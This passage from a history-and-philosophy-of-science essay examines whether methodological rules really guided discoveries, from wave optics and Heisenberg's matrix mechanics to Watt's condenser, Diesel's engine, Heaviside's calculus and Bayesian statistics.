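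Lugg gives examples from both periods. Buffon, Maupertuis and other eighteenth-century scientists speculated freely when induction was supposedly dominant. In the nineteenth century, when hypotheses were supposedly respectable again, Pasteur's study of fermentation and Koch's work on anthrax were narrowly empirical enough to satisfy any inductivist. These cases are a bigger problem for Laudan's general history than for his account of light, since wave theorists could have needed a particular defence even if bacteriologists didn't. Lugg also notes that Laudan chose writers who were unusually interested in philosophy. He recommends looking at the scientific details of published work instead, because the archives are inadequate.

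The historian Jed Buchwald had studied those details for optics. In *Waves, Philosophers and Historians*, his reply to Laudan and Achinstein, he doubts that argument did much to spread the wave theory. He distinguishes theories from working methods. People who used wave methods calculated with wave fronts and with phase, the point a wave has reached in its cycle. Their opponents treated light as bundles of separate rays, which they could count and sort into groups. Neither side generally knew how to use the other's methods to solve the other's problems, so neither could easily show its opponents where those methods failed.

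Partial reflection, in which some of the light striking glass passes through and some bounces back, shows how little a published comparison could prove. Lloyd argued in 1834 that Fresnel had found formulas for it and that the particle theory could not supply any. But those who worked with rays did have formulas, and no instrument of the time could distinguish their results from Fresnel's. Fresnel also had not derived his formulas from the physics of the ether, as Lloyd partly admitted when he credited Fresnel's intuition. Buchwald thinks Lloyd's argument could not have convinced anyone who had done much research with rays. He also thinks Fresnel's case against using forces to explain diffraction had little effect, partly because French physicists then used forces that behaved oddly to explain many things, including heat.

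By the 1840s most papers and laboratory work in Britain and France nevertheless used wave methods. Buchwald attributes this to mathematical tools and instruments that gave researchers many rewarding problems, and to the wave theorists' control of important journals and professional networks. He has found no one who announced that the balance of evidence had changed their mind.

That silence doesn't prove much, because scientists seldom publish their reasons for changing their minds, and younger ones may never have held the older view. But the methods people used are direct evidence of what they adopted, and a method that produces solvable problems gives people a reason to adopt it without any theory of induction. Buchwald and Laudan are also partly explaining different adoptions. Physicists could have adopted wave optics for its tools, while the method of hypothesis became respectable because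 wave optics succeeded. Buchwald himself agrees with one opponent, Achinstein, that those who used rays reasoned just as hypothetically as those who used waves, and with another, Laudan, that wave theorists appealed much more often to an unseen mechanism.

### Heisenberg's rule about observable quantities

In Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, an electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits. When it jumps to an orbit of lower energy, the atom gives off light with a frequency equal to the energy lost divided by Planck's constant. Physicists could measure the frequency and brightness of the light, but they could not observe the orbits. By the early 1920s, they were finding it increasingly hard to explain their measurements with these orbits.

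Heisenberg's 1925 paper laid the basis for the theory that replaced Bohr's. In the introduction, he criticised physicists for relying on quantities that seemed unobservable in principle, such as an electron's position and period of revolution. He proposed a new mechanics "in which only relationships between observable quantities occur". The theory that followed did not use orbits. Someone who read only the introduction would conclude that a philosophical rule had led Heisenberg to one of the most successful theories in physics.

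### The mathematics of dispersion

Duncan and Janssen's *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* traces the mathematics to research on dispersion, the way a material bends light of different frequencies by different amounts. (*Umdeutung*, or "reinterpretation", comes from the title of Heisenberg's paper.) In the older theory of dispersion, light shakes charges inside the material, and the charges respond most strongly when the light's frequency is close to one of their own. Experiments showed that the relevant frequencies were those of the light that atoms absorb and emit. In Bohr's theory, these differ from the frequencies at which electrons orbit.

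In 1924 Bohr's assistant Hendrik Kramers published a formula that dealt with this. He reached it roughly as follows:

1. Calculate how an electron in an orbit would respond to light under classical mechanics.
2. Replace each quantity that belongs to a single orbit with one that belongs to a jump between two states. The orbital frequency becomes the frequency of the light emitted in the jump, and the square of the motion's amplitude becomes the probability of the jump. A rate of change becomes a difference between states.
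3. Make sure that the result agrees with the classical one for very large orbits, as Bohr's *correspondence principle* requires.
4. Assume that the formula also holds for small orbits, where there was no such guarantee.

For an atom in state r and light of frequency ν, the response is proportional to

Σ A(s→r) / [ν(s→r)² (ν(s→r)² − ν²)] − Σ A(r→t) / [ν(r→t)² (ν(r→t)² − ν²)]

where the first sum covers the states s above r, and the second covers the states t below it. A is the probability per unit time that the atom makes the jump on its own, and ν with an arrow is the frequency of the light it gives off in doing so. Physicists could get both from experiments.

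Kramers started from the orbits, but they do not appear in the formula, as he pointed out in 1924. In a joint paper finished over the following Christmas, he and Heisenberg wrote that such formulas would arise "quite naturally". The absence of unobservable quantities was thus a noticeable by-product of the calculations several months before Heisenberg announced it as a requirement.

Heisenberg's new step was to make the replacement at the beginning of the calculation instead of the end. Classical physicists describe an electron's position as a sum of simple vibrations, each belonging to the orbit. Heisenberg substituted an array of numbers x(n,m), one for every pair of states, and kept the equations of classical mechanics. To multiply two arrays he added up the contributions of all the intermediate states k:

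(xy)(n,m) = Σ x(n,k) y(k,m)

The order of multiplication can matter. Suppose x(1,2) = 1, y(2,1) = 1, and every other entry in x and y is zero. Then xy has a 1 at (1,1), while yx has a 1 at (2,2). Max Born recognised these arrays as matrices, and he and Pascual Jordan developed the theory into *matrix mechanics*.

Heisenberg also needed something to replace Bohr's condition for choosing the allowed orbits, and he found it in the same research. When ν is much larger than any of the atom's own frequencies, every term of the form (ν(s→r)² − ν²) is close to −ν². Kramers's formula then reduces to −1/ν² multiplied by

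Σ A(s→r) / ν(s→r)² − Σ A(r→t) / ν(r→t)²

An electron shaken that fast should respond as if it were free, and this fixes the value of the difference. The result is called the Thomas–Kuhn sum rule. Heisenberg told an interviewer in the early 1960s that he had reached it by subtracting the old condition for one state from the same condition for a neighbouring state, then translating the difference "according to the scheme of the dispersion theory".

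Duncan and Janssen conclude that Heisenberg's positivism, his insistence on observable quantities, would have been "perfectly sterile" without Kramers's work. The technical papers strongly support this conclusion. A rule against orbits doesn't specify what to use instead, and most of what Heisenberg used was already in the papers on dispersion. The calculations can't show why he decided to reinterpret the electron's position, when Kramers had translated only the final formula.

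### Whether the rule was an afterthought

Wolfgang Pauli stated the rule clearly in 1919, before Heisenberg had his theory, so Heisenberg can't have invented it to justify a finished theory. Oldofredi and Esfeld (2019) quote Pauli's statement in *Observability, Unobservability and the Copenhagen Interpretation in Dirac's Methodology of Physics*. Pauli, a friend of Heisenberg and a godson of the positivist Ernst Mach, was criticising a theory that referred to the electric field inside an electron. Physicists measure a field by the force on a test body, and they had no test body smaller than an electron. Pauli concluded that a field inside the electron was "fictitious and without physical meaning".

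In December 1924 Pauli applied the same attitude to atoms, writing to Bohr that the assumption of electron orbits was a prejudice and that physicists should adapt their concepts to experience. Born and Jordan invoked the rule in a paper they had completed by 11 June 1925, and cited Einstein's treatment of simultaneity in support. Heisenberg had not yet published his theory, so its success cannot have been their reason for invoking the rule. Heisenberg later recalled that the idea was common among physicists at Göttingen, where he worked with Born.

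The rule was therefore available, but it may still have had no influence on the work. A comparison with John Van Vleck, a young physicist at the University of Minnesota, helps a little in judging whether it did. Van Vleck was the first to publish a full derivation of Kramers's formula and the first to find the sum rule, which he mentioned in a footnote as "tempting (but probably futile)". He had much of the mathematics that Heisenberg used, but he didn't take the next step. He said later that to do so he would have had to be "considerably more perceptive".

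Van Vleck may have lacked the push to abandon orbits that Heisenberg got from Pauli. But he was also working far from the European centres, and he spent the following months writing a long survey of the old quantum theory. Born and Jordan knew Van Vleck's work and had endorsed the rule, but they didn't find the new mechanics either, though they had very little time before Heisenberg did. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that the mathematics led automatically to the theory, but it doesn't establish that Heisenberg succeeded because of the rule.

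It is also uncertain whether Heisenberg was following the rule he stated. Oldofredi and Esfeld describe an alternative from the philosopher Johanna Wolff, who thinks he rejected orbits because they played no causal role in the theory. For instance, the frequency of the emitted light was not the frequency of the orbit. A physicist who dislikes parts of a theory that have no causal role would drop the orbits even if a better microscope might one day reveal them. Pauli's letter and much of Heisenberg's introduction can be read either way.

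The rule probably helped Heisenberg give up orbits that were already causing problems, and dispersion theory supplied nearly everything else. If so, the rule was an actual reason for one step of his work. His introduction gives it a larger role than the calculations justify.

### Einstein's objection and the rule's later record

Heisenberg thought he had learned the rule from Einstein, who had removed absolute simultaneity from physics by asking how anyone could observe it. According to Heisenberg, when they talked in Berlin in 1926, Einstein conceded that he might once have reasoned this way, but said that "it is nonsense all the same". *Quantum Uncertainty and Particle Trajectories* (Ghose, 2026) describes Einstein's example. An electron in a cloud chamber leaves a visible trail of droplets, which everyone was happy to call its path. Einstein asked why the idea of a path should become illegitimate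 as soon as the electron was inside an atom.

Einstein's general point was that "it is the theory which decides what we can observe". The droplets are evidence of an electron's path only to someone who has a theory of how electrons make droplets. So a physicist who is still looking for a theory can't start from a list of observable quantities, because the list depends on the theory he doesn't have yet. Einstein's argument shows that Heisenberg needed a better reason than the lack of an observation for denying that electrons have paths inside atoms, though it doesn't show that they do have them.

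The story of the conversation comes from Heisenberg's recollections many years later, and Duncan and Janssen treat its details with some caution. But Einstein's private letters show that he held a similar view well before 1925. In 1917 he complained to his friend Michele Besso about a mutual acquaintance who had taken Mach's philosophy too far. He wrote that this philosophy "cannot give birth to anything living, it can only stamp out harmful vermin."

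Heisenberg took the criticism seriously. He began asking what the new mechanics implied about measuring paths, rather than whether physicists should exclude them in advance. This helped lead him to the uncertainty principle of 1927, which limits how precisely position and momentum can both be specified.

In the 1940s he nevertheless returned to the rule, hoping to find a new fundamental theory by confining himself to the *S-matrix*, an array of numbers that relates the particles going into a collision to those coming out. Physicists still use the S-matrix, but it did not lead Heisenberg to a breakthrough like the one of 1925. By then he accepted that physicists could know which quantities are truly observable only once they had the finished theory, so the rule could do little to help them find it.

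This later attempt is better evidence about whether the rule works than about why he used it in 1925. His return to the rule suggests that he sincerely believed in it, though the success of 1925 could have strengthened a belief that had been fairly weak. The attempt also shows that the rule does poorly on selectivity, since it equally favoured a project that disappointed him and one that succeeded. Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics is an even clearer problem for the rule. Schrödinger disliked the lack of any picture in Heisenberg's theory, and in 1926 he produced a theory that pictured matter as continuous waves. The two theories made equivalent predictions, so physicists could reach the same results without following the rule.

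Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum mechanics, praised the rule but did not follow it. He wrote in 1927 that any theory that described more than the observable quantities was useless. His equation for the electron, published the following year, had solutions with negative energy, and to make sense of them he supposed that space is full of unobservable electrons. This led him to predict a new particle, the positron. Oldofredi and Esfeld conclude that the rule influenced what Dirac wrote about method much more than how he built theories. Lugg had raised the same possibility about the wave theorists, and Dirac's published equations support it in his case.

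### The Copenhagen philosophy

From 1927 Bohr offered a broader philosophical account of quantum mechanics, which he called *complementarity*. He held that some descriptions, such as those in terms of position and momentum, exclude one another because they require different experimental arrangements, but that physicists need both. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics already existed by then, so complementarity could not have been a reason for inventing either. It could still have influenced how later physicists understood the theory and which rival theories they were willing to consider.

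Beller (1996), in *The Rhetoric of Antirealism and the Copenhagen Spirit*, argues that the founders had no consistent philosophy that could have had an influence. She describes their statements as local and often contradictory moves, made as the physics and the politics around them changed. For example, Bohr thought physicists could not do without classical concepts, but Heisenberg and Born disagreed. In her later book *Quantum Dialogue*, she argues that Bohr and his colleagues won largely through rhetorical skill, and that they presented their view as the only possible one even though they could not always support it.

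Part of her evidence is that Bohr's side changed its claims. According to *Conundrums in Copenhagen* in Times Higher Education, they first argued that quantum mechanics was consistent, in response to Einstein's attempts to find a contradiction in it. When he began to argue instead that it was incomplete, they argued that it was inevitable. A new objection needs a new answer, so the change isn't obviously opportunism, but the claim of inevitability was much stronger and needed more support.

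In *Bohr's Response to EPR*, Fine discusses a more awkward example from Beller. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that if we can predict a particle's property with certainty by measuring a distant partner, the particle must already have that property. They needed measurement only as one *sufficient* way to show that a property is real. Bohr seemed to be paraphrasing them, but he treated measurement as *necessary*. If Beller is right, Bohr attributed to his opponents an assumption they did not need.

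In *Complementarity and Scientific Rationality*, Saunders argues that Bohr was consistent, that his interpretation changed little after 1927, and that it did not depend on any school of philosophy. On this reading, Bohr began with the physical claim that in quantum phenomena we can't ignore the interaction between an object and the apparatus used to observe it. We need such an interaction to locate an electron, but we need to treat the electron as isolated to apply the laws of conservation of energy and momentum to it, so we can't do both at once. Saunders thinks complementarity eventually failed, but not because it contradicted itself.

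Beller and Saunders disagree less than they seem to, because Beller is writing about a group and Saunders about Bohr alone, who could have been fairly consistent while the group was not. Halvorson (2025) supports this reading in *Niels Bohr*, arguing that Bohr had a worked-out philosophy with roots in Danish thought, though not a perfectly consistent one, and that Heisenberg was quick to claim Bohr's agreement where there was none. In 1927 the two argued intensely over the uncertainty principle. Heisenberg explained it by the disturbance that a measurement causes, whereas Bohr thought that an electron's position and momentum cannot both be well defined in the first place.

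Saunders relies on three texts from between 1927 and 1935 that the wider community of physicists could have read, and sets aside any interpretation too esoteric to have persuaded them. This is a sensible way to find out what could have led other physicists to accept Bohr's view, but it cannot show that they accepted it for those reasons. Saunders also doesn't claim that they were right to reject Louis de Broglie's rival theory, in which particles have definite paths. We can learn more about what Bohr and Heisenberg believed from private letters, but many physicists who adopted quantum mechanics never saw those letters.

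Even when physicists say they accept the Copenhagen interpretation, their answer may reveal little about their reasons. In a survey that *Nature* published in July 2025, Copenhagen was still the most popular interpretation. Bolzenetti, in *There is no Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics*, points out that a footnote to the results described it as "not a self-consistent interpretation", and asks what the 399 respondents who chose it were voting for.

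## Inventors' testimony: Watt, Diesel and Heaviside

Inventors often write about where their ideas came from, but they tend to do it years later, and often because somebody has copied the invention or claimed part of the credit. People have credited scientific theories for James Watt's improved steam engine, Rudolf Diesel's engine and Oliver Heaviside's way of solving equations. Theory played a small part in Watt's invention and a large part in Diesel's. Mathematicians supplied the theory behind Heaviside's method after he had been using it for decades.

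### Watt and latent heat

In the early eighteenth century, British mines used Thomas Newcomen's steam engine to pump out water. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The water also chilled the cylinder, so a large part of the next charge of steam condensed while reheating it.

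In the winter of 1763–64 Watt, who made instruments for the University of Glasgow, repaired a small model of this engine. He found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. He also led steam from a tea kettle into cold well water, and found that the steam could boil about six times its own weight of water. He couldn't see how so little steam carried so much heat, so he asked his friend Joseph Black, who taught chemistry at the university.

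Black had discovered that water absorbs a great deal of heat as it boils without getting hotter, and that steam gives this *latent heat* back when it condenses. Watt's result gives a rough value for it. One unit of heat warms a pound of water by 1 °F, so if the well water was at 50 °F, each pound needed 162 units to reach 212 °F. A pound of condensing steam heated six pounds of water, so it supplied about 6 × 162 = 972 units, close to the modern figure of 970.

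Watt had to keep the cylinder as hot as the steam entering it to save steam, but he also had to cool the steam below 100 °F to get a good vacuum, because warmer water boils in a vacuum and fills the space with vapour again. These requirements seemed incompatible until early 1765, when he realised that steam would rush from the cylinder into a second, empty vessel if he opened a passage between them. He could keep this second vessel, the *separate condenser*, cold all the time.

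In *History of the Origin of Mr Watt's Improvements on the Steam-Engine*, written in 1814 and published in 1820, Watt objected to two accounts of where his improvements came from. His friend John Robison, who edited Joseph Black's lectures, had supposed that Watt himself credited them to Black's teaching. Black had said in the lectures that his discovery of latent heat suggested the improvement to Watt. Watt wrote that the theory of latent heat helped him calculate how much steam and cold water an engine needed, but "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made in the engine". He attributed those to two simpler facts, that steam condenses on cold bodies and that water boils in a vacuum at low temperatures.

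The physics supports him. The heat wasted at each stroke is roughly the heat needed to rewarm the cylinder, which depends on the metal and how far it has cooled. If steam had carried much less latent heat, Newcomen's engine would have wasted an even larger share of its fuel, and Watt would have had more reason to keep the cylinder hot.

Robison's more detailed recollections also support Watt on this point. *The Life of James Watt* prints an account that Robison wrote for a lawsuit over Watt's patent in 1796–97. In it he called Watt one of the most zealous partisans of Black's theory, and Watt wrote beside this that he had paid the theory no attention until his own experiments puzzled him. But Robison traced the invention itself entirely to Watt's decision to make an engine whose cylinder was always hot and perfectly dry. Black also wrote a statement for the lawsuit, and he didn't mention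 latent heat when he described how the idea came to Watt.

Historians disagree about how much the steam engine owed to science. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) mentions that some think science contributed little to the engine and gained more from it. Whewell thought that many of Watt's improvements depended on the laws governing heat in steam, and that Watt's observations in turn supported the theory of latent heat. More recently, David Philip Miller's *The Life and Legend of James Watt* describes Watt as a compulsive experimenter whose chemistry of heat underlay much of his work, including his steam engines.

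Miller's conclusion is compatible with Watt's denial. Before he talked to Black, Watt had already measured the heat capacities of iron, copper and wood, the volume of steam, and the steam a small engine used at each stroke. From these measurements he learned where the fuel was going. He owed a good deal to experimental science, even though he didn't get the idea for the condenser from Black's theory.

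Thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and work, came too late to influence Watt. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published its first important result in 1824, five years after Watt died, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) gave the theory a sound basis around 1850. An engineer can now correctly say that Watt's condenser made the engine better by keeping its hot part hot and its cold part cold, and Watt had worked out much of this explanation before Carnot.

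### Diesel and Carnot's ideal engine

Carnot showed that temperature limits what any heat engine can do. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature Th and gives off the remainder at Tc can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. For an engine working between 800 °C (1,073 K) and 20 °C (293 K), the limit is 1 − 293/1,073, or about 73 percent. An ideal engine reaches this limit by following the *Carnot cycle*, which has four phases. According to EBSCO's *Rudolf Diesel*, the gas first takes in heat at a constant temperature, then expands without gaining or losing heat. The engine then compresses the gas, first at a constant lower temperature and then without any exchange of heat.

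Diesel (1913), in *Die Entstehung des Dieselmotors* ("The Origin of the Diesel Engine"), dates his interest to a lecture by Carl Linde that he heard as a student in Munich in 1878. Linde said that steam engines turned only 6 to 10 percent of the available heat into useful work, and explained that a gas expanding at a constant temperature turns all the heat it receives into work. Diesel wrote in the margin of his notes that he should study whether this was possible in practice. He recalled that the wish to build Carnot's ideal engine ruled his life from then on.

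Diesel had described the same aim in patents before he had an engine. This supports the story told 35 years later, which would be weak evidence by itself. In his American patent *US542846A*, filed in 1892, the piston compresses air alone until it reaches the highest temperature of the whole cycle. Fuel then enters gradually, so that the cooling caused by expansion balances the heat of burning and the temperature hardly rises. For burning at 800 °C, Diesel specified a pressure of 90 atmospheres. This agrees with the usual formula for air compressed without losing heat, which gives 293 × 90^0.286, or about 1,060 K (790 °C).

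Such a pressure made the engine heavy and hard to build, and it wasn't needed to ignite the fuel. According to Diesel, liquid and gaseous fuels ignite in a warm engine at between 5 and 15 atmospheres. The extra compression makes sense only if he was trying to get closer to Carnot's ideal, so the theory was clearly one of his reasons for the design.

Diesel's theory was also a reason his first backers supported him. An engineering works in Augsburg and the steelmaker Krupp signed contracts with him in early 1893, when, as he put it, he had only a theory to offer. Most published reactions to the theory had been harsh, but by his account, favourable opinions from Linde and two other professors greatly influenced the firms.

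The companies that bought licences in 1897 could watch a working engine. Engineers from the Deutz gas-engine company started it cold, removed the load suddenly and cut off the fuel while it was running. The fuel savings alone could have been reason enough for Deutz to buy a licence. A Glasgow firm watched the engine for several days but also relied on an opinion from Kelvin, so the theory may have influenced its decision too.

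### The engine that ran

The engine they saw did not burn its fuel at a constant temperature. Diesel had given up that part of the plan in 1893, once he allowed for friction. The planned engine would have added little heat at each stroke, so the expanding gas would have done only slightly more work than it took to compress the air. Suppose expansion yields 100 units of work, compression takes 80 and friction takes 15. Only 5 units of useful work are left. If the engine burns more fuel and lets the temperature rise, expansion might yield 140 units, which would leave 40 after compression, even if friction rose to 20.

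Diesel therefore accepted a lower theoretical efficiency to get more useful power, and chose a compression of 30 to 35 atmospheres. He had also promised in his original patent that the cylinder would need no artificial cooling. The first test engine, finished in July 1893, had no cooling jacket, but the 1897 engine used cooling water.

Moritz Schröter, one of the professors who had supported the theory, tested that engine officially on 17 February 1897. It produced 18 to 20 horsepower, with these results:

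| Share of the fuel's heat turned into | Full load | Half load |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the piston | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Useful work at the shaft | 26.2% | 22.5% |

An efficiency of 26.2 percent was far below 73 percent, but at least two and a half times what Linde had quoted for steam. The table also shows that the engine turned more of its heat into work on the piston at half load than at full load, but lost so much of that work to friction that a smaller share reached the shaft. This problem had changed Diesel's mind. Six days later, he ran the engine at a very small load, where the burning came close to his original plan, and 41 to 42 percent of the heat became work on the piston.

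The theory was therefore right about which way of burning uses heat best, and it led Diesel to the high compression his engines kept. It was a poor guide to which engine would deliver the most useful work, because Carnot's ideal engine has no friction. Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* concludes that Diesel failed to reach Carnot's ideal but still produced the main engine of heavy transport. Constant-temperature burning does not explain that success, although Diesel sincerely aimed for it when he began.

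### Patents and priority disputes

Patents are dated and specific, which makes them good evidence of what an inventor was planning, but inventors also write them to keep competitors out. In a later American patent, *US608845A*, filed in 1895, Diesel repeated his description of burning without much rise in temperature, then explained how to vary the burning in many other ways. Several of the patent's claims cover engines that compress air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, and these claims do not require a constant temperature. Someone who read only them might conclude that ignition by compression had been the purpose all along.

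Diesel complained in 1913 that even scientists believed compression ignition was the main idea of his engine. He had an interest in denying it, because earlier engines had already ignited their fuel this way, and his claim to originality would have been weaker if they were right. But his 1892 patent shows that he was right about his purpose.

By then his reputation was under attack. University of Houston's *Rudolf Diesel*, which summarises work by the historian Lynwood Bryant, counts four books on the engine's origins from around 1912, one by Diesel and three by people trying to minimise his claims. Any agreement among the three critics is weaker evidence than it looks, because they shared a motive.

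Diesel's testimony is more believable on one point because it is incomplete. He had first tried to build an engine that ran on ammonia vapour. He wrote that he did not know how he came to think of replacing the ammonia with hot compressed air and burning fuel in it. EBSCO gives two reasons for the change: air is plentiful, and its oxygen lets fuel burn inside the cylinder. Those are good reasons for using air, and perhaps they were his, but he would probably have given them if he had been inventing a tidy history for himself.

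Watt's lawsuit influenced the evidence in other ways. Robison was ill when he travelled to help his friend, and wrote that the thought of doing Watt an essential service had kept him going. He was sure that the invention took Watt about a fortnight, but he dated it to 1766 in one passage and 1765 in another.

Watt wrote his own statement for the lawyers, "A Plain Story". He listed what others had discovered, including Black's latent heat, and said that he had found the cause of the engine's waste by applying this knowledge. In 1814 he stressed how little the theory had contributed. Both statements can be true if latent heat helped him to understand the waste but didn't suggest the remedy. The circumstances probably explain some of the difference in emphasis. A patent holder in court benefits from clearly separating old knowledge from his own addition, whereas by 1814 the patent had expired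 and only the credit was at stake.

Watt also edited the account of the main witness, Robison. When a publisher reissued Robison's encyclopaedia articles on steam, Watt added notes, marked his changes to the text in italics, and deleted a few passages without replacing them. He suggested that pain and medicines had weakened Robison's memory, and said that he himself had relied on notes made at the time or soon after. Those notes would be better evidence than either man's recollections.

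Watt was consistent, however, about what he was thinking when the idea came. In "A Plain Story" he wrote that the answer came when he considered that steam, being elastic, would rush from a full vessel into an empty one. A Glasgow tradesman reported that Watt told him the same thing in 1817 and said the idea had come to him on a Sunday walk. Neither the court nor the tradesman had any obvious reason to prefer this version. But repeating a story can entrench a mistake in it, and people are often wrong about what prompted their own thoughts. An inventor's word is therefore better evidence of his aim, which he had to keep in mind for months or years, than of what prompted a particular idea.

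### Heaviside's calculus

Heaviside was a former telegraph operator who taught himself advanced mathematics. In the 1880s and 1890s he studied how currents change in cables and circuits after someone closes a switch. These problems involve differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change. He solved them by writing p for "take the rate of change" and then treating p as an ordinary number. George Boole and others had used similar symbols before him, but Heaviside manipulated them much more freely.

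Take a coil with a resistance of one ohm and an inductance of one henry, which means that it resists changes in current. At time zero someone connects it to a one-volt battery. The current I starts at zero and obeys

dI/dt + I = 1

Heaviside's method goes like this:

1. Write the equation as pI + I = 1, so that I = 1/(1 + p).
2. Expand this by ordinary algebra: I = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …
3. Since p means differentiating, let 1/p mean integrating from time zero. Integrating 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2, and three times gives t³/6.
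4. The current is therefore I = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − …, which is the series for 1 − e^(−t).

The answer correctly shows the current rising to about 0.63 amperes after one second and then levelling off towards one ampere. But the algebra doesn't explain why a command to differentiate can be treated as a number. The second step could also have used an expansion in increasing powers of p, 1 − p + p² − …. Since the rate of change of a constant is zero, every term after the first would disappear, giving a current of one ampere from the start. The current does eventually approach that value, but the result is wrong for the first few seconds.

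The Royal Society elected Heaviside a Fellow in 1891, and in 1893 its *Proceedings* published the first two parts of a paper on his operators. Fellows could usually publish there without much scrutiny, but the Society sent the third part to a referee, the mathematician William Burnside, and rejected it in 1894 on his advice.

Heaviside replied that mathematics is an experimental science, in which people find out what works before they can define it properly. He asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. He often checked an answer by reaching it another way or by asking whether it made physical sense, so he was not simply careless. He wrote about proof most scornfully when quarrelling with mathematicians, so his remarks probably exaggerate how little he cared about it. They are still good evidence that he relied on results, because no satisfactory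 proof existed.

Heaviside's defence justified using his method where he could check the answer, but it was weaker as a reply to a referee. A reader can reject the second expansion for the coil because the current must start at zero. In a harder problem, a reader might have had no way to tell which expansion to trust, and Heaviside sometimes used series whose terms eventually grow without limit.

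Thomas Bromwich, a Cambridge mathematician, published a justification in 1916. He replaced Heaviside's operators with an integral over complex numbers, which for the coil is

I(t) = (1/2πi) ∫ e^(pt) / [p(1 + p)] dp

Here p really is a number, i is the square root of −1, and the integral runs along a vertical line to the right of 0 and −1, the points where the fraction becomes infinite. The series in 1/p is the right expansion because it works whenever p is larger than 1 in size, and the line can lie entirely in that region. The series in p works only when p is smaller than 1 in size, and an infinite line cannot fit in that region.

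Other mathematicians and engineers connected the method with the *Laplace transform*, an older device that turns a function of time f(t) into a function of p:

F(p) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−pt) f(t) dt

The transform of the rate of change df/dt is pF(p) − f(0). When the quantity starts at zero, the last term vanishes and differentiating amounts to multiplying by p. Otherwise, Heaviside's shortcut needs a correction. For example, if the coil is already carrying half an ampere when the battery is connected, the shortcut still gives 1 − e^(−t), but the right answer is 1 − 0.5e^(−t).

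These proofs came too late to influence Heaviside, and they did not change the many answers he had got right. They made the method safer for people without his experience, who could now check the starting conditions and choose the right expansion before they had an answer to test. Engineering textbooks later largely replaced his operators with the Laplace transform.

The proofs also left out some cases where the method works. A voltage that grows like e^(t²) has no Laplace transform, because the integral is infinite, yet the equation for the coil still has a solution. In the 1950s the Polish mathematician Jan Mikusiński gave a purely algebraic justification of operators that covers such cases. An engineer who used Heaviside's method only where the Laplace proof applied would have been too cautious.

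## Current practice: Bayesian statistics and its standard philosophy

Heaviside's method worked for decades before anyone could justify it. Bayesian statistics, by contrast, had its main philosophical justification in print by 1954, but few researchers used the methods until computing made them practical around 1990. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) use these methods and think highly of them, but in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* they argue that most of that justification is wrong.

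A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability for each possible value of an unknown quantity. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data into a *posterior*, a revised set of probabilities. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (Sumpter, 2026) gives the example of football fans estimating how often a team's shots go in. If the first two shots miss, taking the observed rate of 0 out of 2 as the true rate would make a goal from the third impossible. A Bayesian who starts by treating every scoring rate as equally likely would put the chance at 1 in 4. A Bayesian who has heard for twenty years that the team scores once in ten shots will stay close to 1 in 10.

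### The case from coherence

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti measured a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. Suppose she thinks a goal is 60 percent likely and a miss is also 60 percent likely. She should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the shot goes in, and 60 pence for one that pays £1 if it misses. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and collects £1 whatever happens. Beliefs that never commit anyone to a guaranteed loss are *coherent*, and coherent beliefs obey the axioms of probability.

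Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion in 1954 from axioms about preferences. One of them is roughly that if you would choose an option if you knew it would rain, and would also choose it if you knew it wouldn't, you should choose it when you don't know. Someone who obeys all the axioms chooses as if she had a probability for every event and a numerical value for every outcome. Gelman and Shalizi accept that anyone who adopts such axioms, along with those of probability, must revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

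Many philosophers and statisticians went further and held that rational learning consists in this kind of updating. On this view, scientists give probabilities to rival theories, and evidence raises some and lowers others. Forecasting provides some support for this view. Sumpter cites a tournament in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events, and the most accurate revised their probabilities often and in small steps, much as Bayes' rule requires. But forecasters usually know the possible outcomes, whereas scientists may not have thought of the right theory yet.

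### Why the methods spread

To calculate a posterior exactly, an analyst generally has to add up probabilities over every combination of values the unknown quantities could take. Ten unknowns with 100 possible values each give 10^20 combinations. Statisticians in the 1980s tried to approximate such sums from a small number of well-chosen points. *Bayesian computation* (2015) describes this as almost the only approach that seemed likely at the time to make Bayesian statistics practical.

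*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) replaces the sum with a random walk. The computer starts at one combination of values and proposes a small random change. If the new combination is more probable given the data, the computer moves there. If it is less probable, the computer moves with a probability equal to the new combination's probability divided by the current one's, and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose there are only two combinations, A and B, and A is three times as probable. The computer always moves from B to A but moves from A to B only one time in three, so in the long run it spends three quarters of its steps at A. The computer needs only the ratio of the probabilities, so it can skip the enormous sum, and the list of combinations it visits serves as a sample from the posterior. In *Gibbs sampling*, a version that became popular with statisticians, the computer redraws one unknown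 at a time while holding the others fixed.

Physicists at Los Alamos published the first Markov chain Monte Carlo method in 1953, a year before Savage's book. According to Robert and Casella's *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008), their runs of at most 80 rounds took four to five hours. Most statisticians took no notice until 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed how widely the method applied. Software for it followed within about a year. Robert and Casella, who heard Smith present the idea in June 1989, say the "real reason for the explosion" was that so many hopeless calculations suddenly became easy. One of Gelfand and Smith's examples separates the variation between groups from the variation within them, a common problem that Bayesians had been unable to solve because they couldn't compute the integrals.

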